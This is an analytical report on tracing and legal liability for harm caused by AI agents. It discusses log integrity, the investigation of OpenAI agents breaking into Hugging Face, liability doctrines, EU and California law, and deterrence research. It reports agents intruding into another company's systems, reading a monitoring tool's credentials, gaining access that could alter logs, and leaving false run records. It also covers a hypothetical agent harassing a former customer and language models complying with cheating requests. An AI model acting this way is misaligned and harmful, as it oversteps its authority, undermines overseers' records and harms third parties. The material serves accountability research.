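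The agent being recorded must therefore not control the log. A separate service, running under credentials the agent cannot obtain, should receive each entry as it is made and let the agent add entries but not change old ones. The operator may also want to remove evidence of its own liability, so it should not have sole control of the log.

A hash chain also cannot prove that an entry was true from the start. If the agent recorded that the customer owed £240, an intact chain shows that the entry has not changed since the outside body received the code, but the debt may never have existed. The chain would also be intact if the agent sent a second email without recording it, or if the clock was wrong. Investigators need independent records to find such errors. The email service's log, for instance, could reveal the missing message.

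### How reliable the Hugging Face records were

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack tested what outsiders can learn from a developer's records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

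The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The estimates were good enough to follow the attack over days. They would be less useful in a dispute about which of two agents acted first if they acted seconds apart.

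The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the research model, which the company had shut down and encrypted. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, and the investigators substantially revised their findings. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, the published account would have relied on a small and unrepresentative part of the record.

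To estimate how much was still missing, Wijk and colleagues looked for the action behind each of 100 random messages between the agents. They estimated that the final set of transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on their main message board. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset. More than 7 per cent contained false records of what an agent had run, although the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

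Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler changes. OpenAI's own account, which covers a later period, gives more reason for caution. According to The Next Web, OpenAI reported that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems and read the credentials of the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had enough access to delete or alter messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that any had done so, because the attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try. Their judgment is sensible, but a last code held outside OpenAI would have been much stronger evidence.

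Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

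These weaknesses hardly affect the conclusion that OpenAI's agents broke in, because Hugging Face's own records support it. They matter more for the findings about why the agents did it and which of them led the effort, since those findings rest almost entirely on OpenAI's transcripts and a model's reading of them.

### What keeping logs costs

Storing text is cheap. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, they would take up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Storage becomes a real expense when a company has hundreds of millions of transcripts, or saves whole computing environments so that investigators can rerun an episode. Wijk and colleagues estimate that reading the transcripts used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or around $300 per transcript. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, but few victims could pay that much themselves.

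Logs also contain personal data about people who never agreed to deal with an agent. The agency's log would hold the former customer's replies, her employer's address and a false claim about her finances. The AI Act allows data protection law to override the six-month minimum, so a company may have a log that it ought to keep as evidence but delete as personal data. As a compromise, the agency could delete a message but keep its hash. The customer could then show that a text on her phone matches the agency's records. The hash would not help if she had only a summary of the message, and it would not preserve what the agent had read before writing it.

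Trade secrets limit what outsiders can see even when the logs survive. Wijk and colleagues' private report included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30 and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators believe that, except where they say so, the cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers have to trust them on this. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

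The most serious problem is that companies may delete logs before a harm comes to light. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was discovered after 72 days, well within the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. But if Anthropic had deleted its logs after six months, the evidence of its January intrusion would have been gone by July, before anyone knew it was needed. The Act requires providers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years, so once the logs are gone, an authority could still find out how the system was designed but not what it had done.

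After an accident, Germany's rule for cars extends the retention period from six months to three years. Authorities can also tell a company to preserve records in a particular case, as fifteen US states did when they told OpenAI to preserve its documents. Both approaches work only if someone notices the harm while the logs still exist. If the agency's agents spent a year encouraging customers to keep contracts they did not need, an investigator who started at the end of that year might find logs for only the last six months.

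## What does the law do when the trail stops short?

It can happen that nobody is liable even when the logs are complete. OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face, and other developers have admitted similar intrusions, but no criminal charges over any of them are publicly known. Criminal law usually requires both a harmful act and a guilty state of mind, and a negligence claim requires proof that the defendant took too little care. If evidence of who caused the harm is also missing, the law can still help the victim in several ways, but most of them risk making someone pay for harm they did not cause.

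### A known culprit, but perhaps no crime

The main hacking statute in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's computers, but prosecutors cannot charge an AI system, so they would have to prove what people at OpenAI knew. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, saw no sign that the companies had told their agents to enter anyone else's network. He thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's own intention to the company behind it. As of July, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) knew of no case on criminal liability under the statute for autonomous hacking by AI agents.

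Federal officials have shown little interest in a prosecution. In September, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the bureau should go after people who create models to commit crimes. He did not want to punish developers who had lawfully built something that a criminal then altered. The July intrusions fit neither description, because nobody seems to have built the models for crime and no outsider had altered them. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. By late September the FBI had announced no investigation.

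Other lawyers think recklessness might be enough. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told the Los Angeles Times that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* reviews two older cases that suggest how much evidence this would take. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pintos killed three people. They argued that executives had known of the flaw and left it in to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. There had been about thirty earlier incidents, and she had ignored repeated advice to muzzle and train the dogs.

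OpenAI had warnings too, in May and June, though they were less direct. A prosecutor would have to show that someone took these as signs that the agents might break into another company. Even that might not be enough under a statute that requires knowing or intentional access.

A model provider is further removed from a crime when a customer commits it. Helping with a crime is generally an offence only if the helper wants the crime to succeed. Just Security contrasts FedEx, which allegedly kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, with Backpage, an advertising site whose staff edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them. Prosecutors dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial, whereas five Backpage executives pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. On that reasoning, Anthropic was not an accomplice to the 2025 espionage campaign merely because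 the attackers used its model. Florida may test the limit of this rule with its criminal investigation of OpenAI over a university shooting, described in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026). The accused had allegedly asked ChatGPT about weapons, timing and location before the shooting.

Civil claims are easier to bring, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims with large enough losses sue for the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. But the first public lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack came from a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), rather than the victim. LASST sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in knowingly or through wilful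 blindness. In support, LASST cites OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to set the agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

LASST seeks a court order against further unauthorised access, but not damages. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Because Hugging Face is not a party, LASST has to show a loss of its own. It argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. If the court rejects that argument, the case could end without a ruling on whether OpenAI is responsible for its agents.

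A victim who claims negligence must show that the defendant was careless, but need not prove intent. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* suggests asking whether the organisation understood what its agent could do, restricted it appropriately, and acted once the risks became apparent. Suppose the broadband agency had tested its agent carefully and barred it from writing to anyone except customers, but the agent found a way around the restriction. The former customer could then lose the case even after proving exactly what happened.

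### Liability without proof of fault

Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay for certain kinds of harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts have long applied this rule to unusually dangerous activities and defective products. The victim doesn't have to prove what the company knew or how carefully it tested, which is often the hardest part to prove from outside the company. But a careful company may have to pay as much as a careless one, and it will probably pass the cost on to its customers.

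Strict liability does not help a victim who cannot tell whose product caused the harm. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes that American product liability law developed around physical goods, so victims of AI agents may also have to persuade a court that an agent is a product. Some plaintiffs are trying to do this. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, and also pleads negligence.

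Under vicarious liability, an employer is legally responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If courts extended it to AI agents, the former customer would not need to know which of the agency's thirty copies had written to her employer, because the agency would be liable for all of them. It would be liable even if it had supervised them well.

Extending vicarious liability to AI systems is not straightforward, because it makes an employer liable for someone else's wrong, and an AI system is not a legal person that can commit one. A Canadian tribunal avoided this difficulty in a 2024 ruling on false information that Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the airline itself responsible for everything on its website, without relying on vicarious liability.

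Courts would also have to decide when an agent has gone beyond its job. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) explains that, under ordinary agency law, an agent can make its principal liable when it acts within its authority, which can come from instructions or from what the principal led others to believe. The broadband agent's email to the employer was at least an attempt to reduce cancellations. It is harder to argue that an agent taking a hacking test had authority to break into an unrelated company.

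Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, a new kind of company run by AI agents and owned by identifiable humans. Every official act would carry a digital certificate unique to the company, and a victim could sue the company in its own name. This would work well for contracts and payments, which would have no legal effect without the certificate. But a defamatory email can do harm without legal recognition, so an agent could send one without the certificate.

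### Inferring carelessness from the accident

In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an upper window of a warehouse onto a man walking past, who could not say what had gone wrong inside. The English court held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, so the accident was itself evidence of negligence. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In its traditional form, it applies if the accident is of a kind that rarely happens without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

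The rule is useful when the defendant has all the evidence. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know who had caused it. California's supreme court let him rely on the inference against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him, which put pressure on them to explain what had happened. But people who did nothing wrong may have to defend themselves, and may lose if they cannot explain the accident either.

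The rule fits poorly when an agent invents a debt, because language models make false statements even when their operators are careful. It fits better when an agent escapes from a test environment that should have been sealed, since keeping the agent inside is the tester's job. But several companies may share control of the test. In the incidents involving Irregular, the testing company managed the environment and the developer supplied the model.

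### One of several defendants did it

In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. A claimant who can only narrow the culprit down to two equally likely companies therefore loses against both, because each is just 50 per cent likely to have caused it.

*Summers v. Tice* (1948) created an exception. Two hunters in California carelessly fired their shotguns in the direction of a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which gun it came from. The state's supreme court held both men liable for the whole injury unless one could prove that the pellet was not his. This rule, called alternative liability, normally requires that every defendant was careless and that the victim has sued everyone who could have caused the harm.

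Suppose two agencies had carelessly let their agents write to strangers, and one of those agents sent the false accusation, but the records no longer show which. Under the *Summers* rule, the former customer could recover damages from either agency, though an agency could clear itself with a trustworthy log. An agency without one may therefore have to pay for a message its agent did not send. The rule also helps little if the message could have come from any of thousands of operators, most of them careful.

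*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) dealt with a larger group. Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she could not identify which one had made the drug her mother took. California's supreme court allowed her to sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its own share unless it proved it had not made the drug her mother took.

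Suppose an AI product causes damage of 1 million dollars, three suppliers have market shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and there is no proof of whose product did it. Under the ordinary rule, the victim gets nothing, because even the largest supplier is no more likely than not to be the culprit. Under market-share liability, the three pay the amounts in the third column:

| Supplier | Market share | Payment by market share | Payment if the smallest supplier's product is four times as risky |
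|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50% | $500,000 | $312,500 |
| Middle | 30% | $300,000 | $187,500 |
| Smallest | 20% | $200,000 | $500,000 |

In any single case, at least two of the three companies are paying for harm they did not cause. Over many cases, each company's payments roughly match the harm it caused, if the products are equally dangerous. With a hundred such victims, the largest supplier would cause about $50 million of damage and pay $50 million. Since *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), California has limited each company's liability to its own share, so if the smallest supplier has gone bankrupt, the victim recovers only $800,000.

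In the last column, the smallest supplier's product is four times as likely to cause the harm as the others, so that supplier accounts for half the risk (80 parts out of 160). Market-share liability would still charge it only $200,000 and make the two safer suppliers pay the rest. Many American courts have therefore refused to apply the rule to products such as asbestos, which vary in how dangerous they are.

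AI models from different developers are probably not interchangeable enough. Every manufacturer made DES from the same formula, whereas models differ in training and safeguards, and the same model behaves differently when given different instructions and tools. How to measure market share is also unclear, since a company might have few customers whose agents make millions of calls a day.

The comparison with DES works better when several companies offer the same model. Most companies selling agent services get their models from outside providers or build on open-source ones, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). If ten hosts run identical copies of an open-weight model and a flaw in it causes harm, a court could reasonably divide the damages among the hosts. But the model would normally have one known developer, whom the victim could try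 to sue without identifying the host. Market-share liability would matter most if that developer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes it easier to prove a case without full evidence. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and the explanatory recitals in the European Union's *PE-CONS 7/24* (2024), the pre-publication version, state that software includes AI systems. The directive treats companies that count as providers under the AI Act as manufacturers and holds them strictly liable for defects.

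A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it holds. This could spare a victim having to make sense of millions of words of raw transcripts.

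A court must presume that a product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence as required;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm; or
- the product caused the damage through an obvious malfunction in normal or reasonably foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. In a case about an AI system, the claimant does not have to explain how the system works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but a defendant that fails may have to pay for harm its product did not cause.

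The recitals give a product that lacks a legally required logging function as an example of a breached safety rule. This example will matter little until the AI Act's logging duties begin in December 2027. It also concerns products that cannot keep logs, so it may not help if a company kept logs and deleted them after six months. The duty to disclose probably would not help then either, because it covers only evidence the defendant still has.

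A victim cannot use any of the presumptions to find out whose product it was. The nearest thing to a tracing duty applies to distributors. If the victim cannot find a liable manufacturer, importer or other such company in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so if the victim has not sued the model provider, whether she can get its logs depends on national law.

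Many victims of AI agents cannot claim under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes Hugging Face. The damage must be death, personal injury, harm to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data not used professionally. Financial loss on its own, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not count. The former customer could not claim for her lost promotion, but she could claim for a medically recognised psychological illness if the forty texts had caused one. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity.

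Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence, in some cases only for particular products. Where the defence still applies, a company might use it when the harm came from behaviour that no known test would have revealed, so part of Matthias's responsibility gap would remain.

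EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were late. By June, only Hungary had adopted its legislation and ten others had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

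A second proposal would have helped people whose claims depend on fault. The Commission's 2022 plan combined a rebuttable presumption of causation with court-ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the plan, and published the formal notice on 6 October. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of an AI system therefore still depends mainly on national law.

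The United Kingdom may follow the EU in applying strict product liability to software and AI systems. Its Law Commission proposed this in October 2026, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. The consultation runs until January 2027, and no law has changed yet.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has taken a narrower approach. Its law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

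AB 316 may have little practical effect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had won with this defence, though it cited Air Canada as having tried it. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, which in a negligence claim includes breach of duty and causation. The bill gives them no new right to logs and no presumption about whose agent was involved.

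Business groups had worried that the bill would keep out any evidence about how an AI system behaved. After an amendment in September 2025, the law expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The agency could not defend itself by saying that its agent decided on its own to write to the employer. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the message, so whether the law allows a defense may depend on how a lawyer words it.

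Srinivasan (2026) argues that AB 316 assumes one AI system with an identifiable developer, and does not say which company loses the defence when agents from several companies interact. The text seems to bar all of them from using it. The more serious gap is that the law does not say how to divide liability among them, and each can still argue that the others were at fault. Srinivasan notes that a court has little basis for dividing fault without a record of what passed between the agents, and proposes compulsory logs at every handoff. She also suggests several possible rules for dividing liability, such as a rebuttable presumption that the company whose agent coordinated the others is primarily responsible.

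### When the nearest person takes the blame

These rules mostly move costs towards companies, but blame may still fall on an individual with little power over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In one of her examples, the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then handed them control in an emergency.

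The safety driver of the Uber test car is a less clear-cut example. Prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The driver was not an innocent scapegoat, because she had been streaming a television programme when she had a duty to watch the road. But she had no say in how the car detected pedestrians or whether one person was enough to supervise it.

Tracing tools could make this problem worse, because many of them are designed to lead to a named person. At the broadband agency, the name on the delegation token might belong to a junior employee who registered the agent on a manager's instructions. The approval log might list a colleague who had to check two hundred messages a minute. Both records would be accurate, but neither would show who set that pace or decided the agent needed no other limits.

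One reply is that several defendants are often jointly liable, which means that the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them. That defendant can then recover part of the money from the others through a contribution claim. Suppose a court orders the agency and the model's developer to pay €100,000 and finds the developer 30 per cent responsible. The former customer can collect everything from the agency, which can then claim €30,000 from the developer. The customer only has to find one liable company, and the agency has more money and better records for pursuing the developer.

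This is a good reply when the first defendant is a company with lawyers and insurance, but a weaker one when the developer holds the evidence or a contract prevents the claim. The EU directive, for instance, allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek repayment from a small software company whose software it uses. Contribution also applies only to money, so Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber case, who pleaded guilty in 2023, could not pass on any part of her conviction.

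## Does being traceable deter harm?

Liability rules determine who pays after a harm, but they prevent harm only if people expect to pay and behave differently as a result. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of how this works in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the simplest version, a would-be offender refrains from an act if the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it, is larger than the gain.

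### How much difference identification makes

Three things have to happen before anyone suffers a penalty. Someone has to notice the harm, investigators have to identify the culprit, and a court or regulator has to impose a sanction. So:

expected penalty = *d* × *i* × *s* × *F*

Here *d* is the chance of detecting the harm, *i* is the chance of identifying the culprit once the harm is detected, *s* is the chance of a sanction once the culprit is identified, and *F* is the size of the penalty.

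Suppose the broadband agency would gain 100 by letting its agent harass former customers, and a penalty would cost it 1,000:

| Situation | Detection | Identification | Sanction | Expected penalty | Does harassment pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 60 | Yes |
| Better identification | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 120 | No |
| Perfect identification, but victims rarely notice | 0.01 | 1 | 0.4 | 4 | Yes |
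| Perfect identification, but sanctions are rare | 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 | 10 | Yes |

With these numbers, the expected penalty for harassment exceeds the gain once the chance of identification passes 0.5. But even perfect identification deters almost no harm if the chance of detection or sanction is close to zero. Both problems arose in 2026: the victims Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, and the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI admitted has led to no publicly known criminal charges. Agent IDs and canaries mainly improve identification, so they would not have solved either problem.

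Doubling the penalty to 2,000 would also raise the expected penalty from 60 to 120. In this simple version, certainty and severity are interchangeable. But Becker showed that raising the chance of punishment deters people who like taking risks more than raising the penalty by the same percentage. The model also assumes that penalties fall only on the guilty, which is doubtful when there are several suspects.

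### Evidence from DNA databases

A DNA database is a good test of whether identifying offenders deters crime, because it can help the police identify them without making crimes more visible or sentences longer. Anker, Doleac and Landersø studied a Danish reform of May 2005 in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*. Until then, the police could register only suspects in the most serious cases. The reform let them register anyone charged with an offence with a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. By October, the share of people charged who were added to the database had risen from 4 to almost 40 per cent.

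Anker and colleagues compared people the police charged before the reform with people charged after it. They left out the summer of 2005, when staff holidays delayed the change. They estimate that registration cut reoffending in the first year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 per cent, and that the effect lasted at least three years.

The deterrent effect of a DNA database is hard to measure because the database also catches more of the people who do reoffend, which can hide the effect. To avoid this problem, Anker and colleagues looked at charges brought before DNA from the crime could have been analysed, which usually takes up to four weeks. A database match could not have contributed to these charges, so a fall in them reflects deterrence alone. From this, the researchers calculate that a 1 per cent rise in the chance of identification (which they call detection), for example from 30 to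 30.3 per cent, reduces crime by 2.7 per cent.

Evidence from the United States also suggests that DNA databases deter crime, but it is less settled. *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime* (Doleac, 2017) used the different dates on which states expanded their databases. In seven states, violent offenders who had given a sample were 17 per cent less likely to reoffend within five years of release, and serious property offenders 6 per cent less likely, according to Popular Science's *DNA databases may deter criminals, but at what cost?* An earlier draft (Doleac, 2012) found that registered violent offenders were more likely to return to prison, apparently because the higher chance of getting caught outweighed the deterrent effect.

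The Danish study is strong evidence that people offend less when they expect the police to identify them. This evidence probably applies best to operators who have proved their identity to a model provider or a registry and know that their agents' actions can be traced to them. It applies poorly to operators who can avoid being traced by opening an account in a false name or running an open-weight model at home, since offenders cannot change their DNA. The people in these studies had also already faced charges or prison, and were deciding whether to commit another crime themselves. Most operators have no such history, and many are companies. Even in Denmark, the researchers found no statistically significant effect on older offenders.

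### Certainty, severity and speed

Research on punishment suggests that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews several studies of longer sentences. One found no clear drop in offending among young people in Florida when they turned 18, the age at which adult courts take over and penalties rise sharply. Another studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people with one, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented.

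Like the model above, Nagin breaks the certainty of punishment into a series of probabilities. He notes that almost all the evidence for deterrence concerns the chance of arrest, not the chance of conviction or prison after an arrest. Arrest may deter by itself because people can lose their jobs or their friends' respect whatever a court later decides. Publicity may affect a named AI company in the same way, but it had much less effect on the operator of MJ Rathbun, who never gave a name.

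Deterrence still requires some unpleasant consequence. In a randomised trial that Nagin describes, the threat of jail made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. A short term was enough, as long as it was close to certain.

In his review, Nagin finds good evidence that visible policing deters crime, but only limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards does. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on tracing after the event. In one experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at crime hot spots, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed less. The DNA studies suggest that investigation after the event can deter too, at least when offenders know the police hold their profile.

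Searching a model provider's logs is investigation after the event. Blocking suspicious requests as they arrive, or turning away agents that have no ID from a website, is closer to a police patrol and might deter more operators than better log searches would. The comparison with policing is loose, though, because much of the harm that agents do resembles fraud more than street robbery.

The speed of punishment may also matter. A review published by the research company NSI (2024) ranks likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by speed and then severity. Nagin is more cautious because researchers have studied speed much less. If speed matters, slow tracing weakens deterrence. Anthropic, for example, took seven months to discover its own January intrusion.

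### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried to deter online abuse by making people traceable. From July 2007, large websites had to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment. Users could still post under a pseudonym, but the authorities could find out who they were. Malicious comments made up 13.9 per cent of the total in 2007, according to the country's communications regulator, and the share fell by only 0.9 percentage points the following year. Other changes during the year could have hidden a larger effect.

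The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in August 2012. It found that illegal posts had not fallen meaningfully and that users had moved to foreign websites, which did not have to comply. The rule also required websites to hold identity data that hackers might steal. In 2011, hackers took the details of about 35 million users from two popular Korean sites.

The model may explain the disappointing result. The rule made commenters easier to identify, but there were so many comments that the chance of a sanction for any one of them probably stayed very low. People also write abuse in anger, without weighing the consequences, while a company deciding how to deploy an agent may weigh them more carefully.

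China's registration system for agents works on the same principle. Operators could avoid such a system as easily as Korean users avoided theirs, unless most services their agents need refuse unregistered agents.

### Vague instructions and deniability

An operator who wants an agent to cheat does not always have to say so. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested what difference this makes in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants observed ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them.

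| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were nearly the same in a second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they do not want to see themselves as cheats. The dial let participants profit from a lie without having to state it, and this deniability makes cheating easier on the conscience even if nobody else is watching.

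When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task, they asked it of machines no more often than of people, but the machines complied more often. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating across this task and a second one about tax evasion, although they earned more by complying. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60 per cent of such requests in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task. Explicitly forbidding the models to misreport reduced their cheating but usually did not eliminate it.

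The experiments did not vary the chance of getting caught, so they do not measure the effect of traceability. They do raise two difficulties for a policy that relies on it. First, 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported alone, with no penalty to fear, so something other than Becker's expected penalty was restraining them, though the tiny stakes may have helped. Second, a complete record of an instruction may not prove what the operator meant by it. The dial setting would be easy to trace to a participant, who could still claim not to have asked for lies.

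The broadband agency is in the same position with its instruction to "reduce cancellations". A good log would make identification almost certain, but if the law requires proof of intent, the chance of a sanction could remain low. Strict liability would remove that protection. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which would help investigators.

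### When the harm is an accident

Someone planning a fraud can decide not to commit it. An operator whose agent causes an accident never decided to cause the harm, so the threat of a penalty can work only through the care the operator takes beforehand. Such an operator has a financial reason to take a precaution if its cost, *c*, is less than the penalty it can expect to avoid:

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *d* × *i* × *s* × *F*

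Here *p*₀ is the chance of an accident without the precaution and *p*₁ the chance with it.

Suppose an accident would cause harm of 1,000, and the penalty is the same amount. The agency can spend 20 to restrict whom its agent may contact, which cuts the chance of an accident from 10 to 2 per cent. The restriction prevents 80 of harm on average, four times its cost. But with the chances from the first row of the earlier table, it reduces the agency's expected penalty by only 4.80. Doubling the chance of identification raises this saving to 9.60, and perfect identification raises it to 16, still less than the restriction costs. The agency would have no financial reason to adopt it unless detection or sanctions also became more likely.

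The operator also has to recognise the danger. When OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test run continue in June 2026, they knew which agents were responsible but did not see how serious the problem was.

Liability can also discourage businesses from checking the credentials of the agents they deal with. Arbel and colleagues expect some to avoid checking because nobody can blame them for what they did not know, and propose making a business jointly liable if it fails to check. Without such a duty, the threat of liability could lead to fewer records and make accidents harder to trace.

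### When the culprit cannot pay

Even an operator certain to face a claim may take too little care if it has little to lose. Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), where "judgment-proof" means lacking enough money to pay what a court orders.

Suppose the agency in the last example is certain to be held liable for any accident but owns only 100. It can lose at most 100, however large the harm. Cutting the chance of an accident from 10 to 2 per cent now saves it 8 on average, so it will not spend 20 on the restriction. It would need assets of more than 250 for the restriction to save more than it costs. Better tracing would not change the agency's decision, because it already expects investigators to trace any accident to it.

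The problem could become common with AI agents, because a person with little money can run an agent that does a lot of damage. One remedy is to require operators to hold insurance or a minimum amount of capital. Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can identify careful operators and charge them less. Another remedy is to make a richer company, such as the model's developer, liable as well. Regulators can also require precautions directly, without waiting for an accident.

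The largest harms could exceed what any company can pay. Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a company pays for the risk while it still can. His proposal depends on the smaller accidents being discovered, which makes detection and tracing more valuable.

The algorithmic corporations that Arbel and colleagues propose could make the problem worse, because their human owners would normally risk only what they had invested and might keep very little money in a company whose agents do dangerous work. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay personally if a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud. They would also consider unlimited liability if experience shows it is necessary.

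### Could penalties deter an AI system itself?

Arbel and colleagues' case for penalising AI agents directly rests on four conditions:

- the agent must pursue fairly stable goals and change its behaviour when the costs change;
- it must learn of the penalty while it is running;
- the penalty must, on balance, set back the agent's goals;
- the penalty must fall on that agent, or on every system that shares its goals.

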